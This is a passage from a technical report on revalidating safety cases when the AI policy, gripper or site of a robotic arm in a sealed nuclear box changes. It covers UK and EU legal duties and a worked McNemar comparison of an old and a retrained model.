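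Barrett and colleagues tried their method on paper, using a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for its products, and an argument about the dangers of superintelligent AI. They report that the exercise improved the decision, the system and the argument. But nobody has yet taken the tests they devised, and one of the researchers co-invented Assurance 2.0. Both proposals are sensible and would cost little compared with a breach, but neither addresses the criticism about outcomes. That would require comparing projects that used the method with similar projects that didn't.

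### What to redo after a change

Each piece of evidence applies to a particular model, gripper, building and set of software settings. If the diagram records these for each piece, the team can see which claims lose their support when something changes. The table is a starting point for the sealed box.

| Change | Evidence that probably still holds | What to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | Tests of the windows, seal and contact strips | Trials on new layouts, trials in hazardous conditions, and staged tests of the monitor with the new model's movements |
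| New gripper | Tests of the windows and the light meter | Failure analysis, grip and crushing tests, behaviour when the power fails, stopping distances, replay tests and all policy trials |
| New site | Tests of the gripper and the controller's code | Envelope limits, measured positions of the windows and port, a sample of local trays, policy trials, and the analysis of who could be harmed |

A new gripper appears in the wrist camera's image, so the policy's input includes something that was absent from its training data. The gripper may also stick out further than the shape the monitor uses to calculate distances. At a new site, technicians may load the trays differently even if the site looks identical.

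Adelard argues that any change to a model's training data or training process is likely to require complete revalidation, because even changing the order of the data can produce a noticeably different model. Updates elsewhere in the system can also make old test data irrelevant. Adelard suggests that keeping a safety case valid may be practical only for systems that seldom change.

The sandbox report is less strict. It says that not every change needs complete revalidation, and recommends an impact assessment to decide how much to repeat. The two approaches are mostly compatible. Adelard's rule suits a retrained policy, because nobody can predict which layouts will be affected. If the change is a new lamp of the same brightness, checking the light level and running a small trial should be enough. The team should write these rules before the first change, when nobody is waiting for the box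 to reopen.

Moving an application to a different use also requires a new assessment, according to the sandbox report, though general lessons can speed up the work. Fewer of those lessons apply if the new use relies more heavily on the AI. For example, a team that has used a robotic arm to move harmless samples under constant supervision will know a lot about its cameras and grippers, but not much about whether it can handle hazardous powder unsupervised.

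### Legal duties when the software changes

ONR describes UK law on nuclear safety as largely goal-setting: it states what an operator must achieve but not how. No rule sets how many rollouts an operator must run after an update. The operator has to show that risks remain as low as reasonably practicable, a duty that Anderson and Dennis trace to the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974.

On a licensed nuclear site, standard licence condition 22 also requires the operator to control any modification that may affect safety, classify it by its safety significance and document why it is safe. Retraining a policy would count as such a modification if it could affect safety, even if the hardware is unchanged.

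When an operator buys the policy from a supplier, ONR accepts that the supplier may do some of the oversight, but the operator remains legally accountable. The contract should therefore forbid unannounced updates and require the supplier to give the team enough information about each new version to judge its effects.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, is due to apply from 20 January 2027 and covers both digital and physical changes to machinery. A change counts as a substantial modification if the manufacturer didn't plan for it, it creates a hazard or increases a risk, and the machine then needs certain new protective measures. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected machinery. A site that retrains a robot's policy itself should check whether this counts as a substantial modification before installing the retrained policy.

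### Re-testing on the same layouts

Suppose the team retrains its policy and runs the old and new models on the same 100 layouts, none of which was used to train either model. The results in this example are invented.

| | New model succeeds | New model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old model succeeds | 82 | 6 |
| Old model fails | 9 | 3 |

The success rate has risen from 88% to 91%. On 85 layouts both models had the same result, so the comparison depends on the other 15, where the new model fixed nine failures and added six. If the models were equally good, each of these 15 would be as likely to go one way as the other. The exact McNemar test calculates the chance of a split at least as uneven as nine to six:

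$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{6}\binom{15}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{15} = \frac{2 \times 9{,}949}{32{,}768} \approx 0.61$$

A fair coin would produce a split at least this uneven about 61% of the time, so the trial gives no good evidence of an improvement. It doesn't show that the models are equal either, because an approximate 95% interval for the difference runs from 5 percentage points worse to 11 better. If the true rates of fixing and adding failures were 9% and 6%, the team would need about 1,300 shared layouts for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

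The six new failures need attention whatever the value of $p$. A technician should watch each video and compare it with the list of hazardous scenarios. In five of them the gripper may have closed beside the pot, but in the sixth the arm may have tilted the pot and pressed it against the port's seal. If the old model's nine failures were all harmless misses, the new model would then have a worse safety record despite its better score.

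The team should also run both models several times on each of the six layouts. A third of Cowling's results changed when the same checkpoint ran again, so 15 changes in 100 wouldn't be surprising even without retraining. If the new model fails five times out of five on a layout where the old one succeeds every time, the difference is unlikely to be chance.

A failure that happens only once in five attempts still counts if it could damage the seal. The team can look for its cause, exclude the conditions that led to it or keep the old model. If the team retrains on the six layouts, it will need new layouts for the next comparison.

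If the new model passes the review and the full trials, it can go into service with stricter controls than the old one had at the end of its service. The sandbox report recommends that operators start with stricter controls and relax each one only when experience shows that it is unnecessary. The arm might start at half speed, with a supervisor approving every descent and harmless powder in the pots for the first few weeks.
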